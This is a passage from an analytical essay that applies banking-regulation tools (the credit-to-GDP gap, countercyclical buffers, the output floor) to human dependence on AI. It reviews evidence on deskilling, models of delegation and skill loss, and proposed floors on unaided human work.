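The rule has the same weakness when applied to credit, the quantity regulators designed it for. Karagedikli and Rummel (2020), in *Weighing up the Credit-to-GDP Gap*, looked at countries where a crisis ended a boom and found that data from the boom kept the estimated trend high for about ten years afterwards. In Malaysia, the credit-to-GDP ratio grew rapidly until the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and then shrank, on average, over the next decade. But the estimated trend kept accelerating until about 2000 and began to fall only five years after the crisis.

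Indonesia's ratio rose from 66% of GDP in mid-1997 to 129.5% a year later, largely because its currency collapsed, then fell to 36% a year after that. The spike distorted the trend for almost twelve years, and the gap did not turn positive again until 2010. Argentina's ratio doubled from 34% to 73% during its crisis of 2001–2002, and its trend took most of the decade to recover. Karagedikli and Rummel argue that credit from a boom should not affect what counts as normal after the crash.

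In the United States the gap went negative in 2010. In a bust, some of the fall reflects a real drop in credit, and a country recovering from a crisis has little use for a high buffer. The problem is that when lending later picks up from a low base, credit can grow for years before it reaches a trend that the last boom inflated, and the guide stays at zero throughout.

*Financial crises, macroprudential policy and the reliability of credit-to-GDP gaps* (Alessandri, Bologna and Galardo, 2021) measures how far the one-sided gap was from the gap an authority would calculate with hindsight. In 26 countries between 1971 and 2018, the later corrections were about as large as the gap itself. Large gaps of either sign tended to shrink once more data arrived, with a correlation of −0.49 between the first estimate and its correction. The one-sided filter overshoots with credit, as it does in the delegation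 example. In most countries, though, the first estimates were on average somewhat too high, so the filter does not always understate risk.

Quast tracked revisions to the estimates and found that the gap later switched sign in 37% of cases, so a quarter that had seemed to have too much credit now seemed to have too little, or the reverse. In Belgium the one-sided gap signalled a need for buffers from the mid-1990s to 2005, and in Brazil from 2008 to about 2017, but later estimates for the same years put credit well below trend. Across 43 countries, the average revision to the suggested buffer was 0.73% of risk-weighted assets, or 73 cents for the small bank with $100 of such assets.

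### Overruling the guide

Drehmann and Yetman of the BIS point out that authorities do not have to follow the guide mechanically. An official who watched delegation level off at 70% could keep the buffer at its maximum and explain why.

This is a fair answer, and Denmark and Norway used such judgement when they rebuilt their buffers after the pandemic. But they were dealing with credit, where a long record shows what such risks can lead to. In quarter 65 of the delegation example, the share has been flat for over a year and nothing has gone wrong. To refuse a release, the authority has to argue that a share of 70% is dangerous in itself. The credit framework doesn't support that argument because it has no threshold for a level.

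Regulators can also rely on the indicator their judgement is supposed to correct. The European Systemic Risk Board suspects this happened in some countries before the pandemic. It could easily happen with AI too, since firms that wanted a requirement lifted could point to a gap of zero.

### Other ways to measure the gap

A better filter would remove some of these faults. The economist James Hamilton argues that nobody should use the Hodrick-Prescott filter, because it creates cycles that are not in the data. For credit, he and Leff recommend the change in the ratio over five years, which needs no estimated trend. Jylhä and Lof propose the 16-quarter change, and Quast proposes a two-year change, which keeps past values of the gap from changing with each new observation.

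Plain changes do better on the path from 10% to 70%. The five-year change is 20 points from quarter 20 to the end of the rise, so a rule that used it would not loosen while delegation was still climbing. Once delegation stops rising, the five-year change shrinks by a point a quarter and reaches zero in quarter 80. The four-year change reaches zero a year earlier, and the two-year change three years earlier. Switching to plain changes therefore prevents the early loosening but only postpones the full release.

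Hamilton also proposes forecasting the series five years ahead from its own past and treating the forecast error as the gap. After a long rise, this method forecasts further increases. Drehmann and Yetman found that in American data from the early 2000s, the estimated coefficients rose as credit boomed, so the error stayed small just before the crisis. Estimating the equation jointly for many countries reduced the problem, since some of them were not having a boom. Joint estimation would help less with AI if its use rose everywhere at once.

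Alessandri and colleagues keep the filter but try to correct its errors. These last for years, so past errors can be used to forecast the current one and adjust the gap. In their test, the share of crisis periods that the gap flagged in advance rose by 29% with the correction, and there were slightly fewer false alarms. At best, such a correction would match the gap calculated with full hindsight. On the delegation path, that gap is negative for the first half of the rise, when the data lie below the smooth curve that the filter draws through the whole record. It peaks at about 11 points as the rise ends, which is a much better time to have a high buffer, and falls below zero about nine years later. Alessandri and colleagues would set the buffer to zero at that point, even though delegation would still be at 70%.

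*Empirical assessment of alternative structural methods for identifying cyclical systemic risk*, a Bank of Spain study, tests several more elaborate models on six European countries and reports that they gave better warnings than the Basel gap, with smaller biases after rapid changes in economic fundamentals. But all of these methods still separate a cycle from a trend, and a permanent rise ends up in the trend however well they do it.

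### The record on banking crises

The strongest argument for the gap, made by the Basel Committee itself, is that it gave the best warning of past crises. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis also found it the best of the variables they compared for signalling when to build up the buffer. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, accept many of the criticisms but point out that the gap has been a reliable single warning sign across many countries and crises. Flaws in an indicator's statistical theory matter less if it predicts crises.

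Drehmann and Yetman tested the competing gaps this way, with data from 41 economies and 27 crises. They scored each gap by how well it separated the quarters before a crisis from normal ones. Hamilton's forecast errors did slightly better when they estimated the equation jointly for all countries, but only by about one more correct quarter in ten years. About 30% of the signals were wrong whichever gap they used, so an authority that followed any of them mechanically could expect to be misled for around three years in every ten.

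The score also depends on what counts as a crisis. Jylhä and Lof repeated the exercise with 95 crises, including quiet ones in which bank shares fell by at least 30% without a panic. The score dropped to about 0.6 for both the gap and the 16-quarter change. Hamilton and Leff add that researchers chose the gap partly because it had fitted earlier crises, so later tests on overlapping data are not fully independent.

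Even so, a warning signal that is right about 70% of the time is useful to a bank regulator, who can compare the cost of a false alarm with the cost of a crisis. Regulators can't yet make that comparison for AI. The Basel Committee could test its thresholds against past banking crises, but there is no record of past disempowerments to show what gap in the delegation share should count as a warning. If the hypothesis is right, a disempowerment may not have an identifiable starting date. The Basel thresholds of 2 and 10 are based on lending such as mortgages and business loans, so they don't justify using the same numbers in an AI rule.

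Research on financial crises suggests a way to avoid loosening the requirement when dependence is at its peak. Drehmann and colleagues found that credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, are a better guide than the gap to when a buffer should come down, because they jump when banks get into distress. A similar AI rule would tighten as the gap widened and loosen only in an emergency, such as a long outage of a major AI system. On the path to 70%, the requirement would reach its maximum in quarter 18 and stay there until an emergency. Institutions would afterward have to refill the reserve they had used, as banks do from their profits, and they could do that only if people were able to take back work they had handed over to AI.

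## Whether dependence on AI can be reversed

Four things might prevent people from taking back work they have handed over to AI. They may have lost the skill through disuse, the colleagues who knew the work may have left, rivals who still use AI may undercut them, or going back may cost more than it saves.

### Skill loss through disuse

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes three kinds of damage. Deskilling is the erosion of an existing skill. Never-skilling is failing to learn a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. Mis-skilling is learning the wrong thing from an AI system's mistakes. According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), which deals with medical training, deskilling is the easiest to undo in principle, because the remedy is to bring back the practice that AI displaced. Someone who never learned the skill has no earlier level to return to. Deskilling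 is also the easiest to notice, since people start failing tests they used to pass.

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, comparing examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on deskilling. It calls the result an early signal, because a change in patients or in the season could also explain some of the drop.

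The Polish doctors still had AI for their other patients, so the study could not show what happens when doctors lose AI completely. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested this with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies in Norway. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

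| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Once it was gone, they did about as well as at the start, after allowing for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results barely changed.

This is the most direct evidence so far that unaided skill survives a period of AI use, but the experienced doctors' phases were only about five months apart on average, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also did not measure unaided detection during the AI phase, so the Norwegian doctors may have lost some skill and recovered it, or never lost any. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established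 solution against deskilling right now."

AI may even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors trained with AI later did better in independent work than those trained conventionally, though the study compared only six doctors.

Studies of learning find more harm. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students GPT-4 for mathematics practice. The students did better while they had it, but scored 17% lower than a control group on a later exam without it. Heydari (2026) notes in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* that a tutoring version with guidance from teachers largely removed this gap.

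*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster, according to Engineer's Codex's *The truth about AI and skill retention*. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* adds that high scorers had asked the AI for explanations, while low scorers had let it do the whole task or their debugging.

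*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a similar pattern in reading comprehension. After the AI was removed, people who had used it solved 76% of the test problems, compared with 89% in the control group, and skipped more problems than that group did. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Participants chose whether to ask for help, so the difference may be due to weaker solvers asking more often.

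*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), another randomised experiment, found no harm after the AI was removed and a modest gain for people with less education. Its follow-up exercise did not require people to apply the same skills to a new task, so it tests deskilling less well than an exam would.

Most of these tests came soon after people had used AI. They show how much people can lose or fail to learn within hours or weeks, but not how long recovery takes.

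Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 was an unplanned test of how developers work without it. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study that found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian developers' output, although they resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. The study covered a short period, and developers had used ChatGPT for only a few months.

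### A model with two stable outcomes

Experiments this short cannot show where years of use lead. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, approach the question with a mathematical model. A person faces many similar tasks and hands a share x of them to AI. The person's skill, s, and the AI's skill, a, both run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance. Two equations give the rates at which skill and delegation change:

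change in s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − x)(1 − s) − d·x·s]

change in x = k·x(1 − x) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the equation for skill, (1 − x)(1 − s) is what the person learns from the tasks they keep, and d·x·s is what they forget by handing over the others, with a larger d meaning faster forgetting. In the equation for delegation, (1 − s)² measures how badly the person does and (1 − a)² how badly the AI does. The person delegates more whenever the AI does better than they do, and k sets how fast they respond.

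If a rule fixed the share of work people delegate to AI, their skill would settle at a single level that depends on that share. When people adjust the share to their results, there are two stable outcomes. They end up either with full skill, delegating nothing, or with no skill, delegating everything. The outcome depends on which side of a boundary they start.

Suppose two translators and the AI all have a skill of 0.5, and d is 2. The first translator delegates 30% of the work and learns slightly more than they forget (0.35 against 0.30). As they become better than the AI, they delegate less, practise more and improve further. The second delegates 40% and forgets more than they learn (0.40 against 0.30). As they become worse than the AI, they delegate more and decline further. For someone exactly as skilled as the AI, the boundary between improving and declining is a delegated share of (1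 − a) ÷ (1 − a + d·a), which falls as the AI improves.

| AI skill | Share that an equally skilled person can delegate before losing skill |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 3% |

If the AI improved to 0.8 while the first translator was still near 0.5, that translator's boundary would be at most 11%. A habit of delegating 30%, which had been safe, would then lead to the low-skill outcome.

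Results at work would give little warning. A person who starts out less skilled than the AI does better with it at first. Huang and Vishnoi prove that this advantage always ends, and that the person would eventually have done better never to have used AI. A more capable AI makes the early advantage last longer.

The proof assumes that practice eventually makes a person better than the AI. Where AI outperforms even the best people, people have a reason to delegate at every skill level, and only the low-skill outcome remains. But people also value skills for their own sake. For example, they still study chess, although programs have beaten every human player for many years. Huang and Vishnoi's model can represent this motive as an extra cost of delegating, which shifts the boundary in people's favour.

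In this model, dependence on AI can be reversed. But while AI is available and better, people keep choosing it, so recovery needs outside intervention. If AI disappeared, skill would grow again from whatever was left. The equation for skill implies that getting back to 0.5 would take 3.1 units of time from a skill of 0.1, and 5.6 units from 0.01.

The two outcomes persisted when Huang and Vishnoi changed the assumptions, for instance by giving people several skills or making the AI better at some tasks than others. When people also learn from the AI's output, their skill in the low outcome no longer falls to zero. If they learn from it as fast as they forget, they keep half the AI's skill. Huang and Vishnoi have not tested the model on people, and their worked example of how to estimate it uses invented data.

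### The claimed threshold near 0.85

Park, Kim and Han (2026) use a similar model in *The enrichment paradox* and get a bleaker result. In their model, people learn in proportion to the skill they already have, plus a small constant of 0.01, so someone who has lost nearly all their skill relearns very slowly. People also delegate more when others do, whether or not the AI is better.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, 50 times for each level of AI capability. Average human skill stayed above 0.80 while AI capability was below 0.80. It then fell to 0.59 at a capability of 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to 0.05 at 0.95. They put the threshold near 0.85, where the fall is steepest, but it ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 when they varied the settings. They describe the low-skill state as nearly irreversible and write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries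 of practice to recover.

The evidence for these numbers is thin. Park and colleagues estimated how fast people forget in four fields (school mathematics, colonoscopy, navigation and flying), but they had only one measured decline for each. A curve with one adjustable number can always be made to pass through one point, so the good fit doesn't show that the model is right. Some of the declines are rough conversions. For example, when 38% of pilots failed a test of awareness, Park and colleagues counted this as a 38% loss of skill. They themselves say that the evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the threshold.

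The larger test fits the model to school scores, with internet adoption as a proxy for delegation to AI. The data are 102 average mathematics scores from the international PISA tests, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The fit is close, but ChatGPT was released only in November 2022, so the scores contain almost no effect of AI chatbots. The average mathematics score across developed countries fell by 11 points in the 15 years to 2018 and by 17 in the next four, which included the pandemic school closures.

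The fitted rates do not support the forecast of centuries either. They are 0.013 for learning and 0.004 for forgetting, and they match the scores only as yearly rates. At those rates, ten years of complete delegation would lower the average student's skill by about 4%, and about eight years of full practice would restore it. The forecast of centuries requires combining forgetting as fast as in the colonoscopy data with learning as slow as in the school data. Park and colleagues' simulations also suggest that recovery is more likely slow than impossible. When they cut the relearning constant from 0.25 to 0.01, recovery took 2.8 times as long.

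The threshold also depends on how one measures AI capability. Park and colleagues divide an AI model's score by an expert's score on four tests: general knowledge, short programming problems, the American medical licensing exam and the bar exam. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in 2025. These tests are old, and the scale stops at 1, so it cannot show further progress. Exam questions also leave out much of what professionals do. If the scale were right, society would have crossed the threshold in 2023 and unaided skill would now be collapsing. The studies of colonoscopy and learning found losses of up to about a fifth, and sometimes none. Those losses could be the start of a collapse, but ordinary lack of practice would be expected to produce similar ones.

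The one hopeful result in the simulations is that an unreliable AI preserves skill. When AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, average skill settled at 0.35 instead of 0.13, because people had to do the work themselves. Real users may wait for the AI to come back instead, in which case they would not get this practice.

*AIDA* (2026), a registry of 709 AI disruptions at 17 providers, compares outages with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where automated programs trade. While OpenAI's services were down, developers released about a third fewer new trading programs, and existing programs traded as usual. Releases recovered on the third day of a disruption. After an outage, they ran at about twice the normal rate, which suggests developers had postponed the work. An outage gives people practice at working without AI only if they cannot postpone the work.

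### Lost staff, rivals and the cost of going back

A person who has lost a skill can practise it again, but a firm also has to keep or find people who know the work. Ford, for example, had expected AI and automated checks to improve the quality of its cars, and its executives later admitted that it had relied on them too much. Over three years it brought back, hired or promoted about 350 veteran engineers and quality specialists, according to the motoring news service GoAuto. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) reports that Ford then came first in an industry quality ranking for the first time in 16 years. Other changes may have contributed to that result.

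Ford recovered know-how without giving up AI. The veterans train younger workers and help improve the AI, and Ford uses 900 AI-powered cameras to look for defects. Motor1 describes the veterans as training their own replacements. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company also expects them to deliver large productivity gains from AI. The recovery depended on experienced people who were still available and willing. A firm that tried this 20 years after it stopped training engineers might find none.

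Competition can stop firms from keeping open the option of working without AI. Suppose two firms each decide whether to train juniors to work without it. Training costs a firm 3 and, because trained people change jobs, benefits both firms by 2 each. If both train, each gains 1. If only one trains, it loses 1 and its rival gains 2. If neither trains, both get 0. Each firm is better off not training, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both trained than if neither did.

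In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) finds the same structure, a prisoner's dilemma, in people's decisions about whether to check AI output. Each person saves effort by delegating without checking, but shared standards of knowledge decline when everyone does this. Hila argues that professional norms and institutional rules can change this outcome by committing people to a standard together. This kind of competitive pressure therefore keeps anyone acting alone dependent on AI, but not an industry or government that can bind everyone.

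Switching costs create a similar barrier even without rivals. A firm planning five years ahead can replace its clerks with AI for $1 million, so it switches once AI would save more than $200,000 a year. Rehiring and training clerks would cost $3 million, so it switches back only if AI becomes $600,000 a year more expensive than clerks. Between those two points, the firm keeps whatever it already has, an effect called hysteresis. The gap widens as know-how disappears. If the people who could train new clerks have retired, raising the cost of going back to $10 million, AI would have to become $2 million a year more expensive.

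Heydari's model includes switching costs of this kind, and he adds that an organisation can change its procedures faster than its people can regain skill. A manager can return a task to a person in a day, but the person may need months to do it well again.

### Backlash and reversals

The philosopher Petr Jedlička accepts that institutions can get locked into a technology, but thinks gradual scenarios leave out the forces that push back. In *Why do we need social singularity?* he argues that in these scenarios feedback always makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people interpret what is happening to them, organise, and sometimes fight.

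English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička expects countries to take different paths and thinks fear of advanced AI could change its course before it arrives. This is an important objection to the idea that dependence on AI is one-way, because such resistance is negative feedback, which can turn a rise into a cycle or a levelling-off.

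History only partly supports Jedlička. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and mechanisation continued. Some of the forces he describes also favour dependence. For example, workers and companies that earn their income from AI would defend it. He does not rule out the gradual scenario running for a long time before unrest interrupts it.

People have recently pushed back against AI and reversed some of its use. In September 2026, the two largest US school districts announced limits on students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported that month in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

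These decisions came before any disaster and protect the age group most at risk of never-skilling, so they fit Jedlička's argument well. But schools face much less competitive pressure than firms, since banning AI does not put them at risk of bankruptcy. Classroom bans also do not stop children using AI at home, and it is too early to know how they have affected children's skills.

Firms have reversed course too. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 customer service agents. By early 2026 its chief executive had ended a hiring freeze because customers needed people, according to Boing Boing's *Ford rehires hundreds of "graybeard" engineers after AI shortcomings*. The same article cites an S&P Global survey in which 42% of companies had scrapped most of their AI projects in 2025, up from 17% a year earlier. A firm that scraps most of its AI projects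 can still delegate more work to AI overall if the few that succeed are large.

Total use of AI has kept rising. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. A year earlier, Tech.eu had reported more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. These figures don't measure the share of work people delegate to AI, because someone who asks one question a week counts the same as someone who hands over a whole job. Data on programming come closer. Park and colleagues cite data showing that the share of an AI assistant's code suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 30% to 34% in six months, and that less experienced programmers accepted more.

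In the known reversals, schools, Ford and Klarna each took back particular tasks after they saw a problem or feared one. These cases do not show that delegation to AI has started to fall across the economy, as it would in a cycle. But they are evidence against the claim that dependence can never be reversed, at least for firms that acted within a few years and could still find experienced people.

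### Observations that would separate the four shapes

The four shapes differ in what happens when AI becomes more expensive, gets worse or is withdrawn.

| Shape | What delegation would do | What unaided skill would do |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle | Fall without an outside push, because heavy use caused failures | Recover as people take work back |
| Reversible trend | Return to its old level at the old price and quality | Recover with ordinary practice |
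| Hysteresis | Stay high after a small change and fall only after a large one | Recover only after a long or compulsory return to practice |
| Strict ratchet | Never fall, whatever the change | Stay low despite sustained retraining |

Comparing groups with different histories would help distinguish a reversible trend from hysteresis. If two hospitals have the same AI at the same price, but one has used it heavily for five years and the other started last month, a reversible trend implies that they should end up delegating similar amounts to it, whereas under hysteresis the difference could last indefinitely. Huang and Vishnoi make the related predictions that people on opposite sides of the boundary should drift apart, that a short delay before getting AI should permanently change the path of people near the boundary, and that a better AI should lower the boundary. It would be strong evidence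 against their explanation if early reliance on AI made no difference to later skill among people who started out equally able.

To establish that dependence on AI is cyclical, researchers would have to show that failures increase as firms delegate more to it, and that firms then cut back because of those failures. Ford's experience fits this pattern, but it is a single case.

Detecting any of these patterns requires testing people regularly without AI. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose dividing the change in a person's unaided score between two tests by the time between them. Huang and Vishnoi recommend choosing the test tasks at random, because people who use AI still do the tasks they are good at themselves, so their unaided work overstates their skill.

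Comparing people's work with and without AI can mislead. Heydari gives an example in which a team's score with AI falls from 90 to 85 while its members' score without AI falls from 80 to 70. The benefit of AI appears to grow from 10 points to 15, although the team is doing worse by both measures. He also points out that withdrawing AI shows what people can do now, but not what they could have done had they never used it. Estimating that requires a comparison group that kept practising.

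A study could settle whether dependence on AI can be reversed for a particular skill by randomly assigning some teams to stop using AI, testing them for a year or more and comparing them with teams that never started. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial comes closest, but it covered only months of use and had no group that had never used AI.

Tests of skill cannot settle the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, because a population could keep its skills and still lose its influence. Researchers could test for that loss by checking whether a government listens to workers less when it relies less on their taxes, and more again when it needs those taxes. Oil-exporting states whose revenue collapsed could provide such evidence now, long before any state gets most of its revenue from taxing AI.

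## Floors that stay in place through good and bad times

Lost skill takes a long time to rebuild, and the people who could teach it may have left, so the safest time to protect it is before anyone notices a problem. A floor does this by requiring a minimum of something protective, such as capital or unaided human practice, in good times and bad. Bank regulators have moved in this direction. Many European authorities now raise the countercyclical buffer before a boom begins, and the Basel Committee has limited how far banks can lower their capital requirements by using their own risk models.

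### Raising the buffer before a boom

Most European authorities had little countercyclical buffer to release in the pandemic. Afterwards, many adopted a positive neutral rate, which is a buffer rate above zero that applies even when they judge risk to be neither low nor high. Britain had been the first to do this. By January 2025, 17 of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) had a policy of this kind, according to the ECB/ESRB survey. Target rates ranged from 0.5% to 2%, most commonly 1%. Denmark and Norway set no target, but raise the buffer early and in steps. The ESRB still counted 17 countries at the end of March 2026.

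The main reason was that authorities doubted they could recognise a boom in time. For more than ten years, debt in Estonia had not persistently outgrown the economy, so the buffer had stayed at zero since the central bank introduced it in 2016. The central bank still considered Estonia vulnerable because it is a small, open economy whose banks lend heavily against property. It now sets a base rate that applies whatever the credit data show, and adds to it when cyclical risk rises.

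A neutral rate also reduces the capital a bank has to add during a boom. If the buffer is at zero when an authority spots a boom, the small bank with $100 of risk-weighted assets has to find $2.50 to reach the full 2.5%. If it already holds 1%, it needs only $1.50 more, which it can more easily save from a year's profits. A neutral rate also means that banks already hold a buffer when a pandemic, war or natural disaster strikes, which no credit indicator could predict because such shocks have nothing to do with lending.

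Most authorities with a neutral rate expect banks to have the same buffer at the top of a boom, but to start building it sooner. Some countries object even to this earlier start. Italy's central bank, for example, thinks EU law does not clearly allow authorities to use the countercyclical buffer against shocks unrelated to the credit cycle, so it uses a different releasable buffer for them.

Authorities often choose the rate by estimating what banks would lose in a moderate crisis. *Informing the positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer using stress test data* (Caccavaio, Cascini and colleagues, 2025) used EU-wide stress tests, in which supervisors estimate how much capital each bank would lose in an imagined recession. It estimated how strongly those losses respond to unemployment, output, house prices and other conditions, then applied the results to a milder recession, modelled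 partly on crises that began when risk was ordinary. An extra percentage point of unemployment raised the suggested rate by about 0.3 percentage points. Two other ECB methods gave rates between 1.1% and 1.8%, similar to those countries have chosen.

Authorities would still cut the buffer below its neutral rate if banks were suffering losses or likely to restrict lending, and most would then normally wait a year before raising it again. Before the pandemic, the three largest Dutch banks had to hold an extra 3% as a permanent structural buffer. The Dutch central bank removed this requirement during 2020 and later introduced a 2% countercyclical buffer for all banks, because it wanted more capital that it could release in a crisis.

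For AI, the equivalent would be to make institutions keep some people able to work without it from the start, before anyone had evidence of harm. This would deal with late detection. When delegation rose by one point a year in the earlier example, the buffer guide never exceeded 0.25%, whereas a neutral rate of 1% would have applied throughout. But regulators base the neutral rate on past recessions, and they have no similar record of losses from AI failures. The rate also stays the same as dependence grows, so an institution would keep the same reserve of people whether AI did 10% of its work or 70%.

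Releasing the buffer is a bigger difficulty. Banks refill their buffers from profits, but institutions that run down their reserve of capable people in an emergency might have no similar chance to rebuild it. A neutral rate solves the problem of noticing a boom too late, but it still depends on a recovery in which the buffer can be refilled.

### A limit on banks' own risk models

Regulators do not release the output floor in bad times. The floor concerns the risk weights that determine how much capital a bank needs. Regulators publish standard weights, but large banks can ask their supervisor for permission to use their own models instead. Lower weights reduce the capital a bank needs, so banks have a reason to prefer models that produce them. As a result, two banks with similar loans can report very different capital ratios.

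Under the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, a bank must use the higher of the total from its own calculation and 72.5% of the total under the standard approach. The Committee gives the following bank as an example.

| | Bank's own calculation | Standard calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Loans in class A | $45 | $80 |
| Loans in class B | $5 | $32 |
| Loans in class C (no model) | $12 | $12 |
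| Market risk | $2 | $4 |
| Operational risk, such as fraud (no model) | $12 | $12 |
| Total risk-weighted assets | $76 | $140 |

The floor is 72.5% of the $140 from the standard calculation, or $101.50, so the bank must use that figure instead of the $76 from its own model. With a requirement of 10.5%, it needs $10.66 of capital instead of $7.98, about a third more. If its model produced an even lower total next year, the bank would still have to use $101.50 as long as the standard calculation gave $140.

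The Committee's stated purpose for the floor is to reduce excessive differences between banks' risk-weighted assets and make their capital ratios easier to compare. The floor is also useful against risk that builds up over time, though the Committee did not design it for that. Because it compares two calculations made on the same day, a bank cannot loosen its requirement by reporting low risk for many years. The buffer guide, by contrast, does eventually loosen after a long rise in credit.

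A floor without a release burdens banks most in bad times. *Full output floor would cut average CET1 ratio by 70bp* applied the full floor to 64 European banks under the recession scenario of an EU stress test. The floor added more than €500 billion to their risk-weighted assets and lowered their average common equity ratio by 0.7 percentage points. The BIS timetable raises the floor in steps from 50% in 2023 to 72.5% in 2028, although the EU started only in 2025.

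The floor applies to the bank's total, not to each kind of loan. In the Committee's example, the bank's model gives class B loans only 16% of their standard weight, which the rule allows. Some countries therefore set separate floors for particular loans. Sweden requires an average risk weight of at least 25% on home mortgages at banks that use their own models, and the ESRB reports that Norway raised a similar minimum from 20% to 25% in July 2025.

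### A minimum share of unaided work

A comparable rule for AI would require people to do at least a set share of a task without it. A 20% floor on unaided work is the same as an 80% ceiling on the delegation share.

Aviation has had rules of this kind for decades. In the United States, pilots may carry passengers only if they have made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days. Private pilots who fall short can make the missing landings with no passengers aboard and then carry passengers again. The requirement does not depend on how good autopilots are or how many accidents there have been recently.

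The rule protects pilots' landing skills better than their thinking between landings. According to Park and colleagues, airline pilots might fly by hand for only 5 to 15 minutes of each flight. They report that pilots' hand skills held up well, but 38–44% of pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what the aircraft is doing and where it is. The evidence on hand skills is mixed, because Haslbeck and Hoermann, whose 2016 study they cite, concluded that automation "erodes fine-motor flying skills among airline pilots". Since 2013 the US aviation regulator has advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is low, but it does not require this.

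A floor on human involvement could count either practice or real work. A hospital might let AI read every scan and have its radiologists practise on old ones, or it might have them read a fifth of new scans themselves. Both keep the radiologists skilled, but only the second keeps the hospital dependent on them for its daily output, which matters if people lose influence when institutions no longer need them. Practising on old scans costs less and is safer for patients, so institutions would probably prefer it.

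A permanent floor is also easier to defend for human skill than for capital. A bank uses up capital when it absorbs a loss, which is why authorities want buffers they can release. People who work unaided during an AI outage do not use up their skill, and they may improve it. An outage therefore gives regulators no reason to lift a practice floor. They would face more pressure to lift it if demand surged while AI was working well, for example in an epidemic, when a hospital would want all available help.

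### How much unaided work sustains skill

The model by Huang and Vishnoi, in which people learn from the work they do and forget the work they delegate, gives an estimate of how high a floor must be. Suppose a rule fixes the delegation share at x. Skill s then stops changing when learning equals forgetting:

(1 − x)(1 − s) = d·x·s

Solving for s gives the level at which skill settles:

s = (1 − x) ÷ (1 − x + d·x)

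As before, skill runs from 0 to 1 and d is the speed of forgetting relative to learning. Huang and Vishnoi use d = 2 in their illustrations but did not measure it, so the table also shows a lower value.

| Delegation share | Unaided share | Skill if d = 2 | Skill if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.11 | 0.33 |

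If people obey the floor, their skill stays at these levels however good AI becomes. But as long as AI is better than they are, they would delegate more if the rule allowed it, so regulators could never remove the floor without losing the skill it protects.

A strict enough floor can make itself unnecessary. In the model, people cut back on AI once they are better than it. To reach that point, the floor has to raise their skill above a, the skill of the AI. When d = 2, the formula simplifies to s = (1 − x) ÷ (1 + x), and this is greater than a only if

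x < (1 − a) ÷ (1 + a)

This is the same boundary as for a person exactly as skilled as the AI. It falls from 33% when the AI's skill is 0.5 to 5% when it is 0.9. If regulators cap delegation below this boundary, anyone who starts with some skill eventually overtakes the AI and then chooses to delegate less. Regulators can then lift the cap, and delegation keeps falling.

The closer the cap is to the limit, the longer recovery takes. If a worker's skill has dropped to 0.1 and AI skill is 0.5, the worker needs 5.1 units of time to reach 0.5 with delegation capped at 20%, compared with 3.1 without AI. With a cap of one third, the worker's skill approaches 0.5 but never passes it.

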